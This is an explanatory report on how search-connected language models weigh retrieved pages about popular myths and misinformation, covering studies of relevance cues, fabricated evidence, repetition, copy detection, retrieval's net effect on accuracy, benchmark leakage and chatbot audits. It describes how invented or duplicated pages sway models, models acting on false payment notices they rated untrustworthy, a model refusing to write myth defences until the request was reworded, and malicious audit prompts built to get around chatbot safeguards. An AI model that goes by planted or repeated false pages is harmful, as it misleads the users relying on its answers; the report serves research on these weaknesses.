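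An unsuccessful search can also make an agent abandon a correct answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the right answer from its agents' search results. All the models it tested then scored lower than they had without search. An agent that would correctly call the 10% figure a myth without searching could therefore get the question wrong if its search returned only brain-training courses and film reviews.

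## When retrieved pages disagree, what does the model follow?

Search results on a popular myth may contradict one another. For example, eight pages might repeat the claim that people use only 10% of their brains while two refute it. In experiments, models tend to follow the pages that address the question most directly and the claims that recur most often. Neither directness nor repetition is a good guide to whether a claim is true when thousands of people have repeated it.

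### Relevance, style and invented evidence

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of real web pages influence a model's answer. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect pages on each side. They then gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

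The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs to see what would raise their win rates. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line stating that the text was about the question, although that line contained no evidence. Similarity to the question also predicted the win rate of the unedited paragraphs for every model except GPT-4.

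Relevance is a reasonable thing to look for, since a paragraph that addresses the question is often the most useful one. But a sales page can easily repeat the user's question in its first line. The models in this study date from 2023. They received the text without its publisher or web address, so they couldn't use the most obvious clue to its reliability.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Facade of Truth* that newer models reject false claims presented without evidence but are vulnerable to carefully fabricated evidence. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims, some blatant and some subtle. GPT-4.1 then invented support for each claim, such as expert statements, and revised that support over several rounds to remove anything that conflicted with well-known facts. Seven models rated the claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

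GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average rating of 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with evidence from the third round. With evidence from an earlier method, the average was only 1.72, so the revision made a large difference. Adding references to an existing paragraph usually adds little, whereas these revisions removed contradictions that a model might have noticed. Ratings rose by 93% across all seven models, although percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

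Some rise in belief was reasonable, because the models saw no evidence against the claims and human experts judged 89.5% of the invented evidence credible. The blatant claims are the closest to popular myths because a model can reject them from memory. GPT-5's average belief score for those claims rose from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still on the disbelief side of the scale.

Falsehoods written by AI might also be harder to spot than older ones, but the ratings in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) don't show how well models detect them. On a seven-point credibility scale, models rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points above AI-generated narratives, but 2.1 to 2.4 points above archived claims that fact-checkers had found false. However, two people who checked 150 of the generated narratives judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and eight misleading, and found none demonstrably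 false. The models therefore had little reason to mark the generated narratives down.

Kanaan and colleagues also wrote 196 notices that really were false, such as requests for payment, and asked five models to rate each one and then act on it. Among the notices a model rated untrustworthy, it still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A low rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will disregard a page. Models' accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. In the 2024 study, their ratings of how convincing a paragraph was were only weakly related to its win rate.

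### Numbers, repetition and order

False pages can make a model less accurate even when they are a minority of the results. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 five documents with each question and replaced the correct answer in some of them with a wrong name. The model answered 36.8% of the questions correctly without any documents, 53.2% with unaltered documents, and 24.2% when 35% of the documents were altered. Many of the unaltered documents may not have contained an answer, though, so the false answers may have outnumbered the true ones.

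In most such tests, a majority of sources also means that the same claim appears more often. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two. They gave 13 open models tables of invented facts, in which a government agency contradicted a social media user. Most models preferred the agency's version when each side had one table. The researchers then strengthened the user's side in three ways:

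- When two users each had their own copy of the table, the models' preference moved towards the users by an average of 33.9 percentage points.
- When a single table named both users as its sources, the preference moved by only 6.2 points.
- When one user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30.0 points.

The models therefore responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to a second source. Telling them to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. In all these tests, the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so models that reason may behave differently.

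Search results often contain the same argument in different words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that all contradicted the answers the models had given without documents. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than raw web text, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

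Paraphrasing had less effect when the model already had one document on each side. In that case, distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although this wasn't consistently true of the smaller models. This is mildly encouraging for famous myths, since a search will often return at least one refutation.

How a retrieval system divides pages can also change their influence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words to four small models either as one record or as four. Splitting the text made the answer it supported 10 to 33 percentage points more likely relative to the opposite answer. Many systems cut long pages into passages before the model sees them, so a long sales page for brain training could outweigh a short correction.

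The effect of order varies between models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented disputes. Changing the order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39.4 points in the opposite direction. The shift was only 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. The top search result may therefore have an extra advantage with some models but not others.

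*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible, as a popular misconception often does.

### Why counting pages misleads

Agreement among most pages is good evidence only if the pages are reasonably reliable and their writers reached their conclusions independently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, shows how much each condition matters.

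Let r be a page's source reliability, the probability that its claims on this kind of question are true. If the myth were true, the page would assert it with probability r. If the myth were false, the page would assert it with probability 1 − r. A page that asserts the myth therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by

r / (1 − r),

and a page that denies it divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each page casts a vote with a weight of log(r / (1 − r)). A page with r = 0.5 has a weight of zero because it is right no more often than a coin toss. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the weights add up in this way only if the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. If they are perfectly correlated, any number of votes has the weight of one.

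Suppose the odds start even, and eight pages assert the brain myth while two deny it. The table shows how the result depends on what else is true of the pages.

| Assumptions | Factor for the myth | Factor against it | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pages have r = 0.6 and are independent | 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 11 to 1 for |
| The two debunking pages have r = 0.9 instead | 25.6 | 9² = 81 | 3 to 1 against |
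| The eight other pages also copy one original | 1.5 | 81 | 54 to 1 against |
| The debunking pages copy one original, but the eight are independent | 25.6 | 9 | 3 to 1 for |

All four rows describe the same ten statements. A system that only counts pages treats every search as if the first row applied. The last row matters because debunking sites copy from one another too, as when two news sites reprint the same fact-check.

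The calculation also assumes even starting odds, but someone who knows some neuroscience would not. It treats the ten pages as a fair sample of what people have written, although a search in the myth's own words may favour pages that assert it. The value of r also depends on the kind of question. If ordinary pages were right only 40% of the time about popular misconceptions, each page asserting the myth would be evidence against it. But a system could use that figure only if it had already identified the claim as a misconception, which would answer the question.

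Most pages are neither exact copies nor fully independent. A hundred teachers may write about the 10% figure without ever reading one another's pages, but if they all heard it in training courses, their errors have a common cause. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

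k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight pages are worth about 1.8, and no number of pages could be worth more than two. Even with ρ = 0.1, the eight are worth only 4.7. The formula is only a rough guide to yes-or-no claims, but applying it to the second row of the table would change the odds from about 3 to 1 against the myth to about 12 to 1.

### Finding out who copied whom

Estimating r is difficult, but a system can at least look up a website's record. It may find no sign of copying in what the pages assert. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based on the reports alone can be right both when one source copied another and when they are independent. For example, suppose two pages, each with r = 0.9, agree that the brain myth is false. From even odds, the probability that they are right is 90% if one copied the other and 98.8% if they are independent.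 A rule based only on the two matching statements must give the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

The wording of pages can provide more clues to a shared origin than their conclusions do. However, Liu and colleagues prove that text alone cannot always reveal which pages share an origin if different patterns of copying could produce the same text.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their detector broke each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of the distinct sequences found in either article appeared in both. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy, but the true share is probably higher because the sample left out most of the collection.

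In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 were not independent. The main causes were news agency stories (52 pairs), sharing between newspapers with the same owner (40) and other licensed content (22). The other 27 of the 150 pairs shared only standard text such as login notices.

The detector caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which counts an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from the earlier article. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a small Microsoft model, and 74% when phi4 was instructed to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source in the ordinary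 way.

These methods would probably do worse on an old myth. Someone who reads the 10% figure in a book and repeats it in a sentence years later leaves little text to compare. The second test also can't distinguish an article that confirms a statement from one that denies it, so it could group a debunking page with the page it refutes, since both may mention the same names and figures.

Shared mistakes may be more useful for tracing pages to a common source, and Metales and colleagues list them among the clues that journalists use. Many writers could independently mention William James when discussing the brain, but two pages that credit him with the ten percent figure probably share a source, such as Lowell Thomas's 1936 foreword.

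Removing the copies that a detector finds can help considerably. Metales and colleagues inserted test claims into real news articles and used their detectors to group the copies. The model phi4 then judged each claim using only the sentence stating it and the outlet's name, taken from one article in each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 67% to 14% when the copies were rewrites, and to 34% when the rewrites had invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, that share fell by 10 points, because repetition had also been leading it to accept true claims.

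The method did not help when two outlets had agreed on a lie and written it up separately. Missed copies are also a problem, because each one looks like a second source. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In practice, the misses were concentrated among particular articles, which made it less common for any copy to get through.

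### Do models discount copies?

Metales and colleagues also tested whether models give less weight to copies without this help. They made up false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to use, and attributed each report to an invented news outlet. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
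|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies of a report should carry no more weight than the report alone. The two small models gave them much more, and the note made no significant difference to this. The increases from one report to three copies were not statistically significant for the Gemini models, although Flash's acceptance rate had little room to rise. Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three wordings, which a single author could easily produce. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them based on one report. It also rejected true claims that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source.

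Repeating a false claim had somewhat less effect when the models had probably learned the correct fact in training. For such claims, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the brain myth should therefore have less effect than the results for invented claims suggest if a model has learned that the myth is false, but not if it has learned the myth as fact.

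Some newer models respond strongly to whether reports are independent when the prompt describes where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues varied whether reports came from separate observations or from the same one. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol relied instead on the sources' past accuracy, and reversed its choice whenever the researchers swapped the two sources' records. The disputes had no single right answer, so these figures don't measure the models' accuracy.

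Shao and colleagues used problems with an exact answer. Each problem concerned a yes-or-no fact and included six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent reports if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if they were exact copies.

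The researchers then told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for duplicates. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers became less accurate. The drop in accuracy almost exactly matched the error that the rule itself introduces, which implies that their answers had been nearly perfect without it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent but more accurate when the reports were exact copies. The best models can evidently do this arithmetic when the prompt gives the reliability and the correlation, but ten search results about the brain don't include either figure.

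## Does retrieval make answers about misconceptions truer on balance?

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong, so it makes answers truer on balance only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. The best evidence comes from experiments that run the same model with and without retrieved pages, which auditors of commercial chatbots can seldom do. In these experiments, retrieval helps most when the model does badly on its own and the pages are mostly right. Recent models already reject most popular myths, so there is less to correct. In several health experiments, retrieval made answers worse.

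### WebGPT and GopherCite

The first encouraging result came in 2021, when Nakano and colleagues found that 75% of WebGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were true and 54% were both true and informative. For GPT-3, the model it was built on, the figures were 58% and 21%. The share of answers that were both true and informative is the better comparison, because GPT-3 often declined to answer and WebGPT rarely did. That share also rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3.

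Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to Bing's filtering and partly to having told the system's human trainers to look for trustworthy references.

WebGPT still quoted some very unreliable pages. One TruthfulQA question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT falsely replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, while GPT-3, which had no search, gave the harmless answer that it had no comment. Nakano and colleagues suggest the cause was WebGPT's training questions, which came mostly from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations, and differed from TruthfulQA's deliberately misleading ones.

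Part of WebGPT's gain over GPT-3 could come from differences other than search. WebGPT was also trained on people's demonstrations and ratings, and its best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model rated highest. The scoring differed too, since human raters scored WebGPT's answers and an automatic scorer scored GPT-3's.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind that did much worse. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google and supported its answer with an exact quotation from one page. On TruthfulQA, 22.4% of its answers were true, compared with 31.0% for Gopher, the underlying model, without search. Most of this drop occurred because GopherCite gave fewer non-answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly,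 from 21.2% to 22.2%.

Raters also judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. Since only 22.4% were true, at least 36.9% of answers were plausible and supported but untrue. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have narrowed the gap.

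When asked how much of the brain a human typically uses, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues point out that such articles exist for the brain myth, but that a search may find no page stating that Red Bull can't make wings grow. A system that must quote a source then has nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

WebGPT may have done better than GopherCite because it generated its own search terms, could quote several pages and was trained on examples from people who were looking for reliable ones. GopherCite used the original question as its search query and included only one quotation. But the two teams also used different models and raters, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

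### Fifty psychology myths

Koopman and Zuccon's 2025 study of psychology myths was better controlled, because the same four models judged each of the 50 statements with and without a retrieved web passage.

The researchers also had a language model write two passages about each myth, one explaining why it was false and one defending it. They told the model not to mention in the defence that the claim might be a myth. The model refused to defend eight of the myths until they reworded the request. The table shows the share of myths that each model endorsed.

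| Model | No passage | Retrieved passage | Passage written to refute the myth | Passage written to defend the myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |

With 50 statements, each myth accounts for two percentage points, so Llama 3.3's improvement and Gemini's decline after retrieval amount to one myth each. Llama 4 endorsed four myths without retrieval and none with it. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

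These totals are so small that a few debatable statements could also change them. The list of myths includes "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", which a model with accurate information might reasonably classify as true.

The written passages had much larger effects. Gemini and Llama 4 each endorsed 8% of the myths without a passage, but the defences raised Gemini's rate to 51% and lowered Llama 4's to 4%. A model's closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to how a persuasive false page will affect it. Ordinary web pages are usually less one-sided than these defences. With retrieved passages, every model except Llama 4 endorsed myths at a rate closer to its rate with refutations than to its rate with defences. Llama 4's rates were all too low to distinguish.

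Retrieval also made the user's stated opinion matter much less. Without a passage, models endorsed more myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement. However, Koopman and Zuccon always searched for the myth alone, so the user's opinion could not affect which passage they retrieved. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, where models wrote their own queries, a user's mistaken suggestion did affect the search.

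### When do the corrections outweigh the new errors?

Three rates determine whether retrieval helps. Let b be the share of questions the model gets wrong without retrieval. The correction rate, c, is the share of those wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and the corruption rate, h, is the share of right answers that retrieval makes wrong.

Without retrieval, the share of right answers is 1 − b. With retrieval, it is

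(1 − b)(1 − h) + bc.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in accuracy:

bc − (1 − b)h.

Retrieval therefore helps only if bc > (1 − b)h, so the corruption rate h must be below bc / (1 − b). The table gives this break-even rate for several cases.

| Wrong without retrieval (b) | Break-even h if c = 25% | Break-even h if c = 50% | Break-even h if c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
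| 24% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 28.4% |
| 8% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

GPT-4o endorsed 24% of the psychology myths without a retrieved passage. If retrieval corrected half of those errors, it could make up to about 16% of the right answers wrong before doing net harm. Under the same assumption, the limit is about 4% for Gemini, which started with 8% wrong. Bad pages can more easily cause net harm in the more accurate model because it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change.

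A better model won't necessarily lose accuracy, because it may also be better at resisting bad pages. Llama 4 evidently was, at least with these passages, but Gemini was not. The passages defending the myths must have led Gemini to endorse at least 47% of the myths it had not endorsed before, about ten times the break-even rate for c = 50%.

An overall score isn't enough to determine the correction rate c and the corruption rate h. GPT-4o went from endorsing 12 myths to eight. It may have dropped four and adopted none, for a correction rate of 33% and a corruption rate of zero. Or it may have dropped all 12 and adopted eight others, for rates of 100% and 21%. The first result would call for pages that refute myths more clearly, and the second for better protection of answers that were already right. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting how many answers changed in each direction.

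### Health questions with good and bad pages

Tests on health questions give a better idea of these rates. Several teams have used questions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a shared test for search researchers. The questions ask whether a treatment, such as toothpaste for pimples, works, and the organisers supply a yes-or-no answer based on medical evidence. For many questions, assessors have also labelled web pages for usefulness, correctness and credibility.

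An early test, *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2023), found that ChatGPT answered 80% of 100 such questions correctly without a web page. With a page, its accuracy was 63%, even with an instruction to use its own knowledge as well. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers only 35 of the questions, which may have been harder. Comparing answers to the same questions also counts against retrieval, because when a page made ChatGPT switch between yes and no, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time. ChatGPT therefore lost about two right answers for each one it gained.

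That ratio doesn't show what an ordinary search would do. For each question, the researchers chose up to three pages that favoured the treatment and up to three that advised against it, so many of the pages were bound to be wrong. Koopman and Zuccon also grouped pages by whether they supported the treatment. A page that supports a useless treatment is wrong, so this grouping doesn't establish their conclusion that evidence reduced accuracy even when it was correct.

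*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 27 general health questions and 22 about COVID-19. Each question had at least one helpful page, which agreed with the medical evidence, and one harmful page, which contradicted it. The models answered with one page at a time and also without any page. The table shows the accuracy of three models when the question was neutral. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of harmful pages at which retrieval would stop helping if every page were either helpful or harmful.

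| Model and questions | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Break-even share of harmful pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5, general | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, general | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% | 24% |

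On the general questions, a harmful page lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 51 percentage points, while a helpful one raised it by only nine. Retrieval would therefore reduce its accuracy if more than about one page in seven were harmful. The threshold for Claude 3.5 Haiku is much higher because its closed-book accuracy was lower. Both thresholds are rough because there were few questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's closed-book accuracy on the general questions runs from 74% to 100%.

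Harmful pages did less damage to answers about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers gave that subject special attention in post-training because misinformation about it was widespread. If so, models may also be less easily misled by false pages about other well-known myths than by those about obscure remedies such as duct tape for warts.

Helpful pages made the most difference when the user's question pointed to the wrong answer. In some questions, for example, the user said their doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work, and asked how it worked. On general questions worded against the evidence, GPT-5 was right 66.7% of the time with no page, 98.7% with a helpful page, and 36.5% with a harmful one.

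### What a real search adds

Amirshahi and colleagues' single-page test did not include the search itself. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, took passages from live Google results for 150 TREC questions. They also used a language model to read the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and record what answer, if any, each result gave. Many results gave none, and 10% to 20% of the clear answers were wrong.

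That range includes the 15% at which retrieval would stop helping GPT-4.1 on general health questions, but it is well below the break-even share for GPT-5. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different question sets, and a model that receives several pages may be able to use a good one to reject a bad one.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave the Google passages to five models, with mixed results. Four did worse on the COVID-19 questions, where they had already done well. On the other two sets of questions, most models did better with at least some of the passages. Weaker models had the most to gain. With a prompt that steered it towards expert sources, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, went from 36% correct to more than 70% on one set.

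Few of the differences were statistically significant. With the plain prompt, two of the 75 comparisons (five models, five separate passages and three sets of questions) were significant. If the passages had no effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about four significant results on average. Each set had only 50 questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The accuracy of the passages had a clearer effect. In another test, the models received three passages at once. They almost never failed when all three gave the right answer, and did much worse when none did, especially on the COVID-19 questions and one of the general sets.

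The researchers also looked at questions that every model had answered incorrectly without search. On the COVID-19 set, an average of 53% of the top ten results gave the right answer across all questions, but only 6% did for these. On the other two sets, the share fell from 50% to 23% and from 60% to 4%. These drops would be expected if models and web pages shared the same errors, and they would make the correction rate low where models most need correcting. However, the evidence is thin because each set had only one to three such questions. Pages that gave no clear answer also counted against the search engine, so the low figures may partly reflect missing information instead of false claims.

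### Better sources, but not always better answers

Retrieval can make answers less accurate even when it is limited to professional sources, so bad pages are not the only problem. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* describes a test with about 70,000 documents on eye medicine, mostly journal abstracts, plus practice guidelines and specialist wiki articles. Healthcare professionals rated answers to 100 questions that members of the public might ask. With retrieval, the average rating for how well the answers cited evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, but the rating for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.035).

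Sambara and colleagues also used medical sources when they tested models on patients' questions that contained false assumptions. Retrieval had the largest effect on MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine. MedGemma addressed at least one false assumption in 71% of its answers without retrieval, but in 36% with it. The share of its answers that went along with a false assumption also fell, from 74% to 43%.

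An accurate passage may not address the misconception, as with the teacher's question about the idle 90% of the brain. Choosing sources by their general quality would not fix this.

### When a search finds the benchmark's answers

Tests of retrieval can also overstate its benefits if the search finds the test's answers. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers are public, and so are the official answers to the TREC questions. A model that searches for one of these questions word for word might find a page that lists the question with the right answer. That would raise its score without making it better at answering questions that aren't in any benchmark.

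When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions from the ELI5 forum, they removed those whose top search results linked to the forum, because GopherCite could have repeated a person's answer.

A modest leak can change a test's result. Suppose a model gets 24% of questions wrong without retrieval, and ordinary pages correct 40% of its errors but make 14% of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy would fall by about one percentage point. Now suppose the search finds the official answer to a quarter of the questions, spread evenly over those the model would get right and wrong, and the model always copies it. The measured correction rate rises to 55%, the corruption rate falls to 10.5%, and accuracy appears to improve by about five points.

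It isn't always obvious what counts as a leak. The 50 psychology myths come from a 2009 book, *50 Great Myths of Popular Psychology*. A review that lists some of them would reveal benchmark answers, but it would also help an ordinary user asking about one of those myths. A data file that pairs each benchmark question with its official answer is more clearly a leak, because nobody would have published it if the benchmark didn't exist.

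Leaks can also make retrieval look less useful than it is. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues note that the 2020 and 2021 TREC questions were public before developers trained some of the models. A model that learned the answers in training would score better without search, so search would have less room to improve its score.

Blocking a benchmark's website during a test would help keep the model from finding the benchmark's answers, but copies may exist elsewhere. Researchers could instead limit the search to pages saved before the benchmark appeared, or write new questions and keep them private. Neither method would remove pages that debunk the misconception, which a fair test should allow the model to find.

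## How accurate are today's search-connected chatbots?

A search-connected chatbot can search the live web before it answers. Most audits of these products test recent political falsehoods, not old myths. Their results depend heavily on who chose the questions and what counted as a failure. In a summer 2026 comparison, chatbots refuted about three quarters of the false stories they were asked about, and failed less often than a page of search links.

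### Chatbots against search engines

In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question worded as if it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot that received this question rejected the premise, and so did Google's AI summary.

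NPR checked the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks and judged whether each one opened with a correct answer or a direct challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as muddled.

About three quarters of the 180 chatbot answers debunked the story in question. Twelve, or 6.7%, did not challenge it at all (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*), which leaves roughly 30 muddled answers. In one answer that fell short of a debunk, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned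 only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. This happened in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The AI summaries above the links failed at a higher rate, so at least ten of the 62 must have failed. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed.

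The test was lenient on search results pages, which passed if they had one sound result among several false ones. A hurried reader might click on a false one, so the chatbots' real advantage could be larger than measured. But the search engines included Yandex, which returned the most conspiracy pages in the 2021 audit by Urman and colleagues. If Yandex caused many of the 18 failures, chatbots would have less of an advantage over Google. The numbers are also small. If all 300 results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, but they concern the same 15 stories, so the evidence is weaker than that.

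AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so avoiding propaganda sites does not explain why the chatbots did better. Some chatbots did assess what they found. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In Claude's case, state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers that failed to debunk the story.

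Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is partly valid for muddled answers, but NPR left those out when it compared chatbots with search engines. The second is correct, so the 6.7% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. It weakens the comparison less, because the chatbots and search engines all received the same 30 questions. Repeating the test with those questions would now be misleading, because Google has updated some of its responses and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

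### Why NewsGuard's error rate doubled

The results of NewsGuard's own audits look much worse. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, saying that as chatbots gained it, they stopped declining questions and began to rely on "a polluted online information ecosystem".

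NewsGuard classifies every answer as a false claim, a non-response or a debunk, so the debunk rates for August 2024 and August 2025 are 100% minus the other two rates. The July 2025 figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
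| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots therefore gave more correct answers in August 2025 than a year earlier, but also more false ones. Part of the rise in false answers came from chatbots no longer refusing to answer. In August 2024, they answered 69% of the questions and repeated the false claim on 18%, so 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every question with that error rate, the share of false responses would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about eight points of the 17-point increase. The end of refusals may explain more of the rise, since the chatbots had probably declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

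The other nine points might come from search, but the audit can't establish this because the companies had also released new models and NewsGuard had used new claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that the developers had also adjusted their chatbots to respond to more prompts. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have had to test the same chatbot on the same claims with search on and off.

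The choice of claims seems to matter a lot. The rate of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year, and web access can hardly have changed that much in a month. According to Euronews (2025), the August audit used only ten false claims. NewsGuard asked about each in a neutral way, in a leading way, and with a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards, which makes 30 answers per chatbot. Axios reported that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, a difference of three answers if the 2024 audit was the same size.

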